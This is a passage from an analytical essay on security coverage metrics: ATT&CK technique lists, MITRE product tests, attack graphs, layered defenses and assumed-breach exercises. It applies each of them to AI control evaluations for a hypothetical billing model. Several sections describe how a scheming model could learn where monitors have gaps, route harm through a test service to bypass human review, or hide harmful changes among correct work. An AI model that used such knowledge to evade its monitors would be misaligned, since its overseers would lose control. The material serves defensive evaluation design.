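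Each exclusion may be sensible, because analysts soon stop reading alerts that are nearly always false. But a rule keeps its technique label no matter how narrow it becomes, so the coverage figure doesn't change. This matters most when a technique has only one rule, which was true of 84 of the 329 technique entries that Sigma covered. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers reviewed exclusions more often in those cases.

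The study is limited as evidence about coverage because many exclusions are probably still correct after three years, and the count doesn't show how many attacks the narrowed rules would miss. Sigma is also a public collection rather than one company's defence, although many companies and products draw on it and so inherit its exclusions.

The same study shows that nobody routinely checks the labels against what the rules match. One Sigma rule detects failed attempts to reach the Windows service manager but carries the label for listing open application windows. After MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, Sigma's maintainers relabelled the whole collection in a single change. This would have altered a chart of coverage by tactic, even though the rules still detected the same activity.

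### What MITRE's product tests recorded

Running attacks against the products avoids some of these problems, because a rule that never fires earns nothing. MITRE has done this since 2018. In each round it imitates one or two known hacking groups on a test network, where vendors have installed their products, and publishes what each product detected at every small step, or substep. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed the four rounds up to 2022, with about 16,400 detections by the products of 37 vendors. The categories changed somewhat from round to round, but Shen and colleagues summarise them as follows:

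| Category | What the product showed | Visible | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Nothing, because it had no sensor on that type of system | No | No |
| None | Nothing, although it had a sensor there | No | No |
| Telemetry | That the event happened | Yes | No |
| General behaviour | That the event was malicious | Yes | Yes |
| Tactic | That it was malicious, and why the attacker did it | Yes | Yes |
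| Technique | That it was malicious, why the attacker did it, and how | Yes | Yes |

MITRE also marked detections that arrived late or that appeared only after the vendor had changed the product's settings. From the categories, Shen and colleagues calculate two scores:

visibility = visible substeps ÷ all substeps

analytic coverage = substeps flagged as malicious ÷ visible substeps

Analytic coverage leaves out every substep the product failed to see, so a product that sees less can score higher. Suppose one product sees 50 of 100 substeps and flags 45 of them, and another sees 90 and flags 72. The first scores 90% and the second 80%, even though the second flagged 27 more substeps.

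The results for Archive Collected Data, in which an attacker packs up files before stealing them, are the clearest evidence against measuring coverage by technique. In the 2020 round, every product with a result for this technique saw it. In the 2022 round, one of 30 did. Most products had higher visibility than before, and average visibility across techniques was about 80% in both rounds, so a general decline in the products doesn't explain the drop. Shen and colleagues attribute such differences to the procedure, because attackers can carry out one technique in very different ways. A vendor could have honestly marked the technique as covered after the 2020 round and then missed it in the next. Results for a single technique rest on few substeps, so a swing this large isn't typical, but one case is enough to show that passing one test of a technique doesn't establish coverage of it.

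Vendors have also been able to choose the unit that suits them. The security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the 2020 round. Those steps contained 174 substeps, of which CrowdStrike's product saw 152 and raised an alarm for 64. The product therefore scored 100%, 87% or 37%, depending on the unit and the meaning of "detected". Shen and colleagues say that the company's claim doesn't match the results. The claim could be true if seeing any part of a step counts as detecting it, but a buyer would be unlikely to guess that from the advertisement. Even a perfect score would have applied only to the 46 techniques in that round, about a quarter of the catalogue.

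Shen and colleagues also found that average analytic coverage across techniques rose from 70% to 86% between the 2020 and 2022 rounds. But MITRE's data for those rounds included no count of false alarms, so a product that flagged everything as malicious could have scored 100%. Later rounds have included a test in which all the activity is harmless, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*.

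Newer tests try to report the outcomes separately. In September 2026, SE Labs, a British testing company, launched a programme that follows each attack from beginning to end. Its results, due in January 2027, are meant to distinguish products that identified malicious activity, products that interrupted the attack before it could do serious harm, and products that detected the attacker but let the attack continue. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, also reports that participation in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 11 in 2025. If vendors now split among different tests, old claims of 100% will be harder to compare with other results.

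### Sixteen techniques out of twenty

Even with correct labels and fair tests, coverage would not measure the chance of catching an attacker, because that chance also depends on which technique the attacker uses. Suppose a defence always detects 16 of 20 techniques and never detects the other four, giving it 80% coverage. It has an 80% chance of catching an attacker who picks one technique at random, but no chance of catching one who knows the four gaps and uses one of them.

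The chance of detecting a single action depends on two things for each technique: p, the probability that the attacker uses it, and d, the probability that the defence detects it when used. Over the whole list,

chance of detection = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p₂₀d₂₀

A defence with detection rules for 16 of 20 attack techniques has 80% coverage. It would catch 80% of an attacker's actions if the attacker used all 20 techniques equally often and the defence detected every use of the 16 and none of the other four. Real attackers use some techniques more than others. If they used the four uncovered techniques for half their actions, the defence would catch 50% of their actions. If they never used those four, it would catch 100%, so the coverage figure is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the share caught. Real rules also miss some ways of carrying out a technique. If each of the 16 rules caught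 only half the uses of its technique, the defence would catch 40% of the actions of an attacker who used all 20 equally often.

An attacker who knows the defence will always use the technique least likely to be detected. Adding rules for three of the four gaps would raise coverage to 95%, but the defence would still never catch this attacker, who would use the fourth.

The difference grows when an attack takes several steps. If an attacker needs three different techniques and picks them at random, all three go unnoticed with probability 4/20 × 3/19 × 2/18, or about one time in 285. An attacker who knows which four techniques the defence misses still gets through every time, provided that three of them are enough to reach the goal.

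That proviso matters because the four gaps may not be enough for a usable attack. An outsider also has to find them, and in this example a random trial has an 80% chance of setting off an alert. Many criminals reuse the methods that worked last time and never study the defences. For these attackers, p can be estimated reasonably from records of past attacks, and a coverage figure weighted by those values would be a much better estimate than the plain percentage.

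### The case for keeping the list

The best argument for measuring coverage is that it shows a team what to work on next. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* sorts 333 techniques relevant to hospitals and similar organisations into tiers, partly by how widely they occur, and puts 42 in the top tier. Sigma had rules for 12 of these (29%), and Atomic Red Team had tests for 43%. The study treats the 12 rules as ready for a hospital to deploy immediately and the other 30 techniques as a backlog for detection writers. A hospital can infer little from the 29% about how safe it is.

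Coverage can help an organisation choose safeguards. Rahman and Williams compared 298 safeguards from a NIST catalogue with 188 ATT&CK techniques, using an existing table of which safeguard mitigates which technique. Only 101 of the safeguards mitigated any technique, and a set of 20 mitigated 134 techniques. An organisation starting with nothing would find those 20 far more manageable than all 298. The table doesn't show whether a safeguard stops a technique completely or only helps a little, so the organisation would have some protection against the 134 techniques, but not necessarily complete protection.

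Most of the objections above don't apply to this use of coverage, because it doesn't depend on the percentage being accurate. If someone has mislabeled a rule, the team will usually discover the mistake when it investigates the apparent gap, and will lose a few hours. If an attacker knows the gaps, the team has more reason to look for them first. Turning the list into a target causes problems, however, because the quickest way to fill an empty box is to write a weak rule. MITRE's guidelines warn against treating the techniques as a checklist and against assuming that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough. Virkud and colleagues blame the misuse less on ATT&CK than on the market, in which vendors need sales pitches and buyers need some way to evaluate them.

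### A coverage figure for an AI control setup

Operators of an AI model could calculate coverage in the same way if they had a list of harmful actions to use as the denominator. No established list has the standing of ATT&CK, so suppose the operators of the billing model write their own, with 20 entries. The entries might include changing the amount on an invoice, copying customer records to an outside address and widening the model's own permissions. The operators then perform each action in a test, with these results:

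| Meaning of "covered" | Entries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The action leaves a log entry | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| The monitor has a check for it | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| An alert fired in the test | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Someone or something stopped it in time | 9 of 20 | 45% |

The 100% in the first row is easy to achieve because the setup already logs every command, and it is the least informative figure. Shen and colleagues give a close parallel in Email Collection, a technique in which the attacker gathers a victim's messages. In the 2020 round, the products recorded it 95% of the time but flagged only 38% of what they recorded, because ordinary users collect email too. Harmful changes to the billing code would also be easy to log but hard to tell from harmless ones.

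The last row shows only that, on the day of the test, this version of the setup stopped nine of the 20 listed actions in the form in which the operators performed them. The 11 failures give the operators a list of repairs, and any of those actions that the model has the access to carry out is a hole in the defence. Like the marker actions, the listed actions can also serve as a regression test.

The 45% doesn't mean that the setup has a 45% chance of stopping a scheming model. To estimate that chance, the operators would need to know how often such a model would choose each action, and nobody has records of real cases to estimate this from. They would also need some assurance that the list was complete. Even ATT&CK is incomplete, and MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception about it is that it contains every attack technique. A list that one team wrote for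 its own model is likely to have larger gaps.

Knowledge of the gaps is a more serious problem in AI control than in network security. An outside intruder usually has to discover a company's defences by trial and error, but a model that reads the company's code and documents as part of its job might learn which checks exist without setting off any of them. For operators who want to plan for that possibility, the lowest detection rate on the list matters more than the average. In the example, assuming the test result would repeat, the lowest rate is zero, for the eight entries that raised no alert, and the 60% average does not describe those entries.

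The operators can make the figure more informative by splitting up broad entries. "Harmful change to the code" could cover a deleted file, a wrong tax rate and a rounding error that favours one customer, and the whole entry would count as covered if the monitor caught only the deleted file. If the operators test several versions of each action, they can report that the monitor caught, say, two of ten harmful code changes, instead of marking the entry as covered after one successful test. They should also record any exclusions they add to reduce the monitor's alerts, and retest the affected entries each time. Otherwise the monitor may gradually stop flagging the model's most common kinds of work while the coverage figure stays at 80%.

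## What do attack paths show that lists of techniques miss?

A coverage list treats each technique separately, so it doesn't show whether an attacker can get from one to the next, or whether the defence monitors for a technique in the right places. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) models two machines behind a firewall, one of which runs a database. An intrusion detection system recognises remote logins, but only in traffic between these machines and the outside world. A list would count remote login as covered, yet an intruder who gets into the first machine unnoticed can log in from there to the database machine without setting off an alarm.

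They found this route with an attack graph, a diagram of the ways an attacker could move through a particular system towards a goal. A technique list has one entry for remote login, whereas the graph has a separate step for each pair of machines where an intruder could log in from one to the other.

### Nodes, steps and goals

Security researchers developed attack graphs in the 1990s to show how an attacker might combine the separate weaknesses that scanners find. Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, define a node as a stage of the attack, such as having an ordinary user's account on a certain workstation. Each step from one node to another has preconditions and effects, like an action in a simulated attack.

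Jha and colleagues list these preconditions for a remote login: the intruder has user access to the first machine and none to the second, the network connects the two, and the second machine accepts logins from the first without a password. The login gives the intruder user access to the second machine. Jha and colleagues note that ordinary users do this legitimately, so a step in an attack graph need not exploit a flaw.

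Swiler and Phillips build the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. Their software can work backwards from the goal, finding every step that leads to it, then the steps that make those possible, until it reaches the attacker's starting position. In one example, an insider with an account on one workstation wants files from a protected server. The services that the insider would need for a direct attack are switched off on the server but still running on a neighbouring workstation. From there, the insider can capture the password of somebody logging in to the server, a route that a scan of the server alone would have missed.

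Each step can also have an estimated probability of success. If the steps are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives a route's chance of success. Software can then find the route most likely to succeed by replacing each probability with its negative logarithm and running a standard shortest-path algorithm. Swiler and Phillips expected the estimates to be rough, so they recommended examining all the routes that come close to the best one.

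### Why the number of routes grows so fast

An attack with ten stages and three ways to complete each has only 30 possible steps, but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. The order of steps can multiply the count further. As *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) points out, some graphs contain duplicate routes that differ only in order, and an attacker can take ten unrelated steps in more than 3.6 million orders.

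The nodes also multiply if each one describes everything the attacker has gained so far. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on securing virtual networks, explains that k possible gains produce 2ᵏ combinations. Twenty gains therefore produce over a million. When Jha and colleagues added two machines and four kinds of attack to their example, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 steps. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a graph of the same size, which took two hours to compute for five machines and eight kinds of attack.

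Ammann and colleagues propose giving each fact about the system its own node, instead of each combination of facts. The same problem then needs at most 229 nodes. This works if the attacker never loses anything it has gained, an assumption they call monotonicity. They argue that the assumption is reasonable for most break-ins, but they leave out cases where defenders catch the attacker. This omission is serious when testing an AI control setup, where the response to an alarm may be to take away the model's access. The graphs in *Safety Graph* (2026) record the conditions that a step makes false as well as those it makes true, so they can represent some of these losses.

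### Watching steps and watching routes

A graph allows two measures of how much a set of monitors covers:

step coverage = watched steps ÷ all steps

path coverage = routes with at least one watched step ÷ all routes

Suppose an attacker at entry point E can reach goal G by three routes: E-A-G, E-B-G and E-A-C-G. The routes use six distinct steps: EA, AG, EB, BG, AC and CG.

| Steps watched | Step coverage | Routes watched | Path coverage |
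|---|---|---|---|
| EA, AG, AC, CG | 67% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| EA, EB | 33% | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| AG, BG, CG | 50% | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The first arrangement has the most monitors, but it is the only one that leaves a route open, through B. EA and EB together form a minimum cut, the smallest set of steps such that every route must use at least one of them. A single step can't cover every route, because E-A-G and E-B-G share no step.

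Watching a route doesn't guarantee detection. Suppose each monitor independently detects half of the attacks that pass it. With monitors on EA and EB, the defence catches 50% of attacks whichever route the attacker takes. With the four monitors in the first row, it catches 75% of attacks along E-A-G, 87.5% along E-A-C-G and none along E-B-G. The four monitors do slightly better against an attacker who picks a route at random, catching 54%, but they catch nothing if the attacker knows where they are and takes E-B-G.

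Path coverage can mislead in the same way as technique coverage when it falls just short of 100%. In the ten-stage attack, watching two of the three ways through every stage takes 20 monitors and leaves one route unwatched. Path coverage is then 99.998%, but an informed attacker still gets through. Three monitors, one on each way through any single stage, would cover every route.

### Choosing where to put the monitors

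Standard algorithms find a minimum cut quickly when each monitor watches one step. The problem is harder when one safeguard affects many steps, as real safeguards often do. A patch, for example, may block one technique on every machine. In the two-machine network, every route to the database uses the same three of the four modelled techniques, so blocking any one of the three on both machines would close every route. Jha and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of techniques to block is NP-complete, so an exact answer can take impractically long on a large graph. A simple alternative is to keep choosing the technique that breaks the most remaining routes, and they can bound how much larger the resulting set is than the smallest one.

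In *Advanced Vulnerability Analysis and Intrusion Detection through Predictive Attack Graphs*, Noel and Jajodia use a similar method to place sensors on a company's network, part of which a business partner can reach. An attacker trying to reach the company's servers could use five links between groups of machines. They show that two well-placed sensors can monitor all five links.

One of those two sensors would give 100% path coverage by itself. It monitors three of the links, and neither of the links it misses leads directly to the servers, so every complete route crosses a link it monitors. The second sensor adds earlier warning and, on some routes, another chance to notice the attacker. Noel and Jajodia object to placing sensors only at the edge of a network because an attacker who slips past them there can do everything else undetected.

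Swiler and Phillips suggested requiring at least k monitors on every likely route. In the six-step example, watching each route twice takes five monitors, because the two short routes have only two steps each and the defenders must watch all four steps. The extra monitors are worth adding only if they detect things the first ones miss.

### MITRE's attacks redrawn as graphs

The step-by-step results of MITRE's product tests don't show which steps depended on which. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the 2022 attacks as graphs to test whether the products could have followed them from step to step. They linked two steps if the first started the program that carried out the second, or wrote a file that the second read. They then removed the steps each product had missed and counted the remaining connected pieces. The attacks involved six machines, so a product that missed no important links would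 leave six pieces, or five if it didn't support the one Linux machine. Missing a crucial step would break a chain and leave more pieces.

By this measure, 25 of the 30 products detected a connected attack. Six of the 25 didn't support Linux and detected nothing on the sixth machine, so 19 could follow the attack across all six machines. These results show only that the products had the evidence, because the researchers drew the links themselves. A product may have recorded two related events without connecting them.

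MITRE's blocking tests give some indication of whether products connected the steps of an attack. In nine tests, with up to 22 products in each, between 53% and 95% of products blocked the attack. Shen and colleagues studied two tests in detail and judged at which step the malicious purpose had become clear. In both, 21 of 22 products (95%) eventually blocked the attack, but that score doesn't show how early they did so. In the first, 19 had blocked it by the time a document had downloaded and run a malicious program. The other three blocked it later or never, although they could see the connected steps. The second attack began with a stolen password and a login that looked normal. Only about half the products blocked it when the intruder ran a downloaded program, and most of the others blocked it only once the program was collecting information about the machine.

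Four of the other tests split a single chain of steps from the detection test into shorter attacks, so the products had less context to judge by. The products blocked these attacks 73%, 55%, 68% and 91% of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that products need to connect steps before they can respond with confidence. That is plausible, especially for the 55% result, where the attack consisted of two steps that an administrator might also take. But some of the shorter attacks also used stealthier methods, and the products blocked one attack 91% of the time despite having less context.

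The evidence that products failed to connect events across machines is also indirect. The attacker used similar tools and methods on one machine and then another, and the share of products that blocked the attack fell from 95% to 73%. Shen and colleagues found no sign that products used what they had seen on the first machine to protect the second.

### When several layers miss the same attack

Defenders often put several safeguards on one route, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

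0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Suppose that half of the attacks that pass the first layer exploit a blind spot that all three layers share. Those attacks, 10% of all attacks, get through every layer. Each layer still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one in nine of the remaining 90%. If those other misses are independent, they add 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1%. The total is 10.1%, roughly 13 times the first estimate. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would reduce the total only to about 10.0%.

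Tests of security products show that failures can overlap in this way, but the amount of overlap varies between tests. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) reports NSS Labs tests in which nine firewalls faced 1,711 attacks on software flaws. Each firewall missed 4% on average. If the failures had been independent, no attack would have been likely to pass more than three firewalls, but eight attacks passed all nine. Across pairs of network security products, the average joint failure rate was 0.8%, compared with 5.8% for a single product. Adding a second product therefore helped a great deal, though independent failures would have lowered the joint rate further, to about 0.3%.

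Boggs, Du and Stolfo (2014), in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, found much less overlap. They collected spam emails linking to malicious websites, let deliberately vulnerable computers follow the links, and kept the email, web address, network traffic and downloaded file from each successful attack. They could then test more than 40 products of different kinds against the same attacks, which they grouped into 36 clusters. On average, the products overlapped only slightly more than they would have if they were independent. The best antivirus product detected 29 clusters and the best system for rating web addresses detected 22. Together they missed three, compared with an expected 2.7 if they were independent.

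The two studies give opposite explanations for their results. Frei blames vendors' reliance on the same sources of information about attacks, while Boggs and colleagues suggest that vendors may share too little of it. Neither study tested its explanation. The results could also differ because Frei's firewalls were all the same type of product, while Boggs and colleagues included products that examined different evidence. Boggs and colleagues also tested only widespread, untargeted attacks, and they expected some of the cheaper layers to do worse against targeted ones. An attacker who knows about a blind spot common to every layer can use it every time, which would raise the 10.1% in the example to 100%.

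Neither study gives a rate at which the layers around an AI model fail together, but they could do so in obvious ways. Two monitors built from the same AI model may misjudge the same actions. A reviewer who sees only a monitor's summary of an action may repeat the monitor's mistake. Operators can measure the overlap, as Boggs and colleagues did, by showing every layer the same test actions and recording which ones each layer misses. The later layers have to judge all the actions, including those an earlier layer would have stopped. Otherwise the operators learn only how the later layers handle actions that got past the earlier one, not how they would perform if it failed.

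### A graph of the billing model's permissions

For an AI deployment, a useful graph would mostly contain accounts, permissions and assets. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* (2015) describes company networks this way. In its example, hundreds of people use one server, and an intruder who controls that server can steal their passwords. Two of those people administer other machines, so their passwords let the intruder into those machines to steal the passwords of two more people, who both administer the company's most valuable machine. Each permission may have a good reason, but together they give the intruder a route to that machine. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon call this kind of attack an identity snowball, because the intruder gains more people's privileges with each machine.

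In the billing company, the starting node would be the model's own account, and one goal might be the customers' card numbers. The model can't read them, but the billing software can, so one route is to propose a change to that software, get an engineer's approval and have the release service install the new code. Suppose a test service also runs every proposed change before the engineer sees it. If someone once gave that service access to the real customer database, the model has a second route that bypasses the engineer. A list of the model's own permissions wouldn't show this route, because the access belongs to the test service.

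The graph also helps operators choose a repair. Stopping the model from proposing changes would close both routes but also end its useful work. Giving the test service a database of invented customers would close the second route with little disruption, and the operators could concentrate their monitoring on the first. They should include the control setup among the graph's goals, with nodes for the monitor's settings, the logs and the reviewers' accounts. Microsoft's rule is that everything a valuable asset depends on needs the same protection as the asset, and the assets in this graph depend on the person who can approve a release.

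Some harm doesn't need a long attack path. If the model proposes a wrong tax rate and the engineer approves it, every account has acted within its permissions. A graph can mark the approval as a step to watch, but it doesn't show whether the engineer would spot the error.

The main weakness of any attack graph is that it contains only routes built from the steps and permissions its makers know about. Swiler and Phillips concede that an assessment is "only as complete as allowed by the coverage of the database" of attack steps. Software can combine known steps into routes nobody had considered, an advantage over a list, but it can't supply a missing step or permission. Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs include every attack possible in their model of the network, but not attacks that the model leaves out. Microsoft advises defenders to study the network as it is, since diagrams go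 out of date. For the billing model, that means building the graph from current permission records and checking what each service can actually reach. The finished graph would be valuable to an attacker, as Swiler and Phillips warn of their own system's data, so the operators should keep it where the billing model can't read it.

Steps missing from the graph also affect where to put the monitors. Suppose the six-step graph omits a direct step from E to C. Monitors on the minimum cut, EA and EB, would miss the route E-C-G, although path coverage on the drawn graph would still be 100%. Monitors on AG, BG and CG would catch it, but this arrangement requires one more monitor and leaves less time to respond before the attacker reaches G. Neither arrangement would catch an omitted step directly from E to G.

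## Is a control evaluation an assumed-breach exercise?

An attack graph of the billing company starts from the model's own account, so the opponent already has access before the first step. Security teams have tested networks from that position for years in assumed-breach exercises, and a control evaluation begins in almost the same way. The two become less alike after someone raises an alarm, because a company wants to remove an intruder but return its model to work.

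### The assumption that someone is already in

In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) division that protects government information, told a conference that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Fox News called this a rare public statement of the NSA's view. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, found little new in it, since good security already had several layers and allowed for breaches. WikiLeaks was then releasing US diplomatic cables, and the suspected source was an army intelligence analyst with authorised access. Plunkett declined to discuss the case, but her assumption covers a leak by an insider as well as a break-in.

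Microsoft makes the same assumption for its cloud services and treats every application, identity and network, internal or external, as already compromised. It says it adopted the policy after seeing other organisations suffer breaches despite their efforts at prevention, not because its own cloud had been breached. In a note on its red-team white paper, Microsoft (2016) suggested that customers consider putting more resources into detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets.

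NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) turned the idea into rules: deny access by default, log every access and configuration change, and monitor continuously. In one of its examples, the same restrictions apply to an outsider who has taken over an employee's computer and to an employee with bad intentions. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) calls for continuous checks on "non-person entities" as well as people. Non-person entities include devices, and an AI model with its own account seems to fit the category too.

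### Setting up an exercise

An assumed-breach exercise tests whether a defence built on these rules works. The attackers start inside mainly to save time. Breaking in can take up much of the exercise and prove only that someone can break in, according to *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) by SpecterOps, a security company that sells these exercises. Starting inside leaves the whole exercise for testing whether the defenders would notice an intruder and how they would respond. This doesn't test the organisation's outer defences, so SpecterOps tests those separately when a client is mainly worried about them.

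The foothold should be something a real intruder could plausibly have obtained. Secureworks' *Adversary Simulation Exercise*, for example, offers two weeks of testing from a compromised computer or a stolen password for remote access. The organisation and the testers then agree on a goal that would do real damage to the business if achieved. The examples in Praetorian's *Assumed Breach Exercise* (2026) include moving money to a nominated bank account, getting into an executive's mailbox and stealing customer data. A specific goal makes it easier to judge whether the attack succeeded.

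A small group called the white team agrees the scope, timing and rules with the attackers. According to IBM, the team's members, who include the head of security, are the only people in the organisation who know about the exercise. They referee it and step in if it threatens normal operations. They can also tell defenders who find something suspicious whether the exercise caused it, so that nobody dismisses a real intruder as part of the test. The defenders don't know when the attack will come or what methods it will use, and Microsoft expects its defenders to respond as they would to a real attack.

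The exercise ends when the attackers reach the goal, the defenders remove them or the time runs out. The two sides then compare records, and the organisation gets a timeline of what the attackers did and when. (In purple teaming, the two sides compare notes throughout.)

SpecterOps runs its penetration tests from the same kind of foothold, but the testers don't try to hide. It makes sense to test the billing model this way first. SpecterOps recommends red teaming only to organisations that have already fixed their common and easily exploited weaknesses.

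### Five months without an alarm

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published detailed accounts of two such assessments. Neither was strictly an assumed-breach exercise, because in both cases the red team had to break in first, but most of the recorded activity happened after the break-in.

In early 2023, CISA began an unannounced assessment of a large federal civilian organisation. It lasted about eight months. The red team imitated hackers working for a hostile state for the first five months, then worked with the defenders for the last three. CISA released the findings the following July (CISA, 2024).

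The team took control of the organisation's main network, reached its most sensitive servers and moved on into partner organisations. The defenders did not recognise any of this as an intrusion. After meeting its first objectives, the team imitated less skilled attackers to attract attention. When CISA told the security centre about the test in the fifth month, staff there had not asked whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and they did not appear to be investigating.

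Some of the defences had worked. Security software on individual computers had detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, but the defenders did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators had also noticed something odd and investigated it for weeks without the security centre knowing. The red team saw them investigating and worked around them. "Undetected for five months" therefore describes the organisation's response, though some staff had noticed signs of the breach.

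The investigation was difficult too. Logs often went back only 60 to 90 days, less time than the team had spent inside. Analysts trusted records on machines that the team controlled, and misjudged when the breach had happened. Staff discussed the investigation using accounts on the compromised network. CISA advised the organisation to write a procedure for handling alerts and audit it regularly, to collect logs centrally, and to conduct investigations over separate channels. It also advised looking for abnormal behaviour instead of known attack tools, because the defenders had grown used to catching their own red teams' methods and missed nearly everything else.

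The other assessment, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), took about three months at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The defenders did much better in one part of the network, where they detected a good deal of the team's activity and over several weeks reduced its foothold to four machines. However, they started looking only after CISA had reported the weakness the team used to get in, so this doesn't show that they would have noticed the team unaided. The team and its contacts in the organisation eventually told the defenders to stop responding and only report what they saw. This let the team continue testing, but it also means that nobody knows whether the defenders would have removed the team from the network.

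The team then staged 13 events to provoke a response. In one, it created a powerful administrator account. The organisation had an alert for this, but it was switched off. The defenders turned it on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared. A marker action would reveal a broken link in an AI control setup in much the same way. In another event, the team sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, and the organisation cut off the team's access hours later. When the team ran fake ransomware on the computers of nine employees, two reported it, while one of the others kept closing the program and carried on working.

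CISA's team could not see all the organisation's responses and had no white team to help judge them, so some defenders may have done more than the record shows. Two organisations are also too few to show how common these failures are. But in both, a detection tool produced an alert that nobody read, and this kind of failure is easy to miss in a test that ends when the alert fires.

### The same test, point by point

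The two kinds of test compare as follows:

| | Assumed-breach exercise | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | A machine or account that an intruder could have taken over | The model's own account, with the permissions its job requires |
| Knowledge of the defence | Usually what the attackers find out as they go | Often a full description, in case the model could find it out |
| Goal | Damage that matters to the business | A harmful action, usually hidden among legitimate work |
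| Cost of stopping the opponent | Disruption while defenders remove it | Loss of the model's useful work |
| Measure of success | Whether and when defenders noticed, and what the attackers reached | How often harm gets through, and how much useful work and reviewers' time the safeguards cost |

The two are most alike in their starting access, and assuming that access is easier to defend for a model. Managers sometimes object that an assumed-breach exercise skips getting in, the hardest part of an attack. The billing model doesn't need to break in, because the company gave it the account. A control evaluation does assume that the model will try to misuse its access.

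CISA's federal assessment supports giving the attackers full knowledge of the defence. Its red team was able to read the organisation's detection rules from machines it had taken over, and avoided the files and actions that the rules covered. A model that works on the company's code might be able to do the same. If the operators think it could learn only part of the setup, they can run the evaluation with and without the description and compare the results.

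A scheming model's goal is more constrained than an intruder's. Unlike a red team, which does no work for the company it attacks, the model has to do its job well enough to stay in use. In the billing example, it would have to prepare thousands of correct invoices for each harmful change. This leaves it fewer opportunities for harm, but the correct invoices also make the harmful changes harder to find.

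Control evaluators are more careful than most red teams to account for the disruption a response causes. At the infrastructure organisation, removing the red team would have required shutting down a critical server and disrupting hundreds of systems. Nobody did this, because it was only a test. A control evaluation would have to count that disruption.

The two methods could learn most from each other in how they measure success. A red-team exercise runs one long, realistic scenario with the organisation's actual staff. A control evaluation can repeat a short task hundreds of times and produce a rate, but evaluators often measure only as far as the monitor's verdict or use a stand-in for the reviewer. Suppose the billing model's monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful actions, and the reviewers deal with two-thirds of the flags in time. An evaluation that counts every flag as a success would report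 a 90% success rate, but the setup would stop only 60% of the harmful actions.

Operators could find out about the missing third by running an assumed-breach exercise on the deployment. A tester would use the model's account for two weeks and try to get a false tax rate approved for release. Two people would act as the white team, ready to intercept the change before it reached a customer, and the engineers who review the model's work would not know about the exercise. Unlike a marker action, the false rate would look like ordinary work, and the tester would choose when and how to submit it. One such exercise would reveal little about the setup's average performance, but it would show how real reviewers behave when they are busy.

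### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

The comparison between models and insiders has spread beyond AI safety research. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) made it in the security trade press in August, after OpenAI accidentally intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, brought the idea to a much larger audience. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), a report in The Next Web, summarizes his advice as assuming that any advanced model could be compromised and containing it from the start.

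In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) points out that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to particular lines of code but can't do the same with a model. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He asks what a company can do without solving alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match those of its operators. Companies already know how to manage powerful people by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. He says that models need the same treatment whether or not they are malicious, because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence.

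Nadella concludes that whatever governs a model's access must sit outside the model, where the model can't bypass or alter it. Models can check each other's work, but he warns that a company relying on this alone may end up with one opaque system monitoring another. His seven principles include never letting a model verify its own work, always letting an authorised person stop a model mid-task, and continuously testing the whole system against failures and attacks. He also wants the evidence about a model's behaviour kept out of that model's control. CISA's federal assessment shows why, since analysts there trusted records that the intruders could alter.

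Microsoft sells both AI models and security products, so it stands to gain if companies accept this argument. The argument could still be right, and the recommendations closely match the control setup around the billing model. But Nadella offers only principles, with no measurements of how well they work.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, make a more formal case for the US government. Their memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces official definitions of insider risk to two elements: an insider has authorised access and does damage, intentionally or not. Models in government now have that access, and in experiments models have taken actions that would count as damage. Yet most of the government's rules define an insider as a person, so programmes built on those rules may not cover models. The memo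 recommends testing models in the circumstances where the government will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding safeguards for whatever both measures miss. It also acknowledges that a model's behaviour in a hostile laboratory test doesn't necessarily predict its behaviour in use.

### Invented insiders among real employees

If models resemble insiders, research on catching human insiders should help in designing control evaluations. But according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), a review of the field, no comprehensive set of real insider data was public. Most of the recent studies instead used artificial data from Carnegie Mellon University about an invented company. One of the insiders in that data performs 42,438 actions, of which four are malicious.

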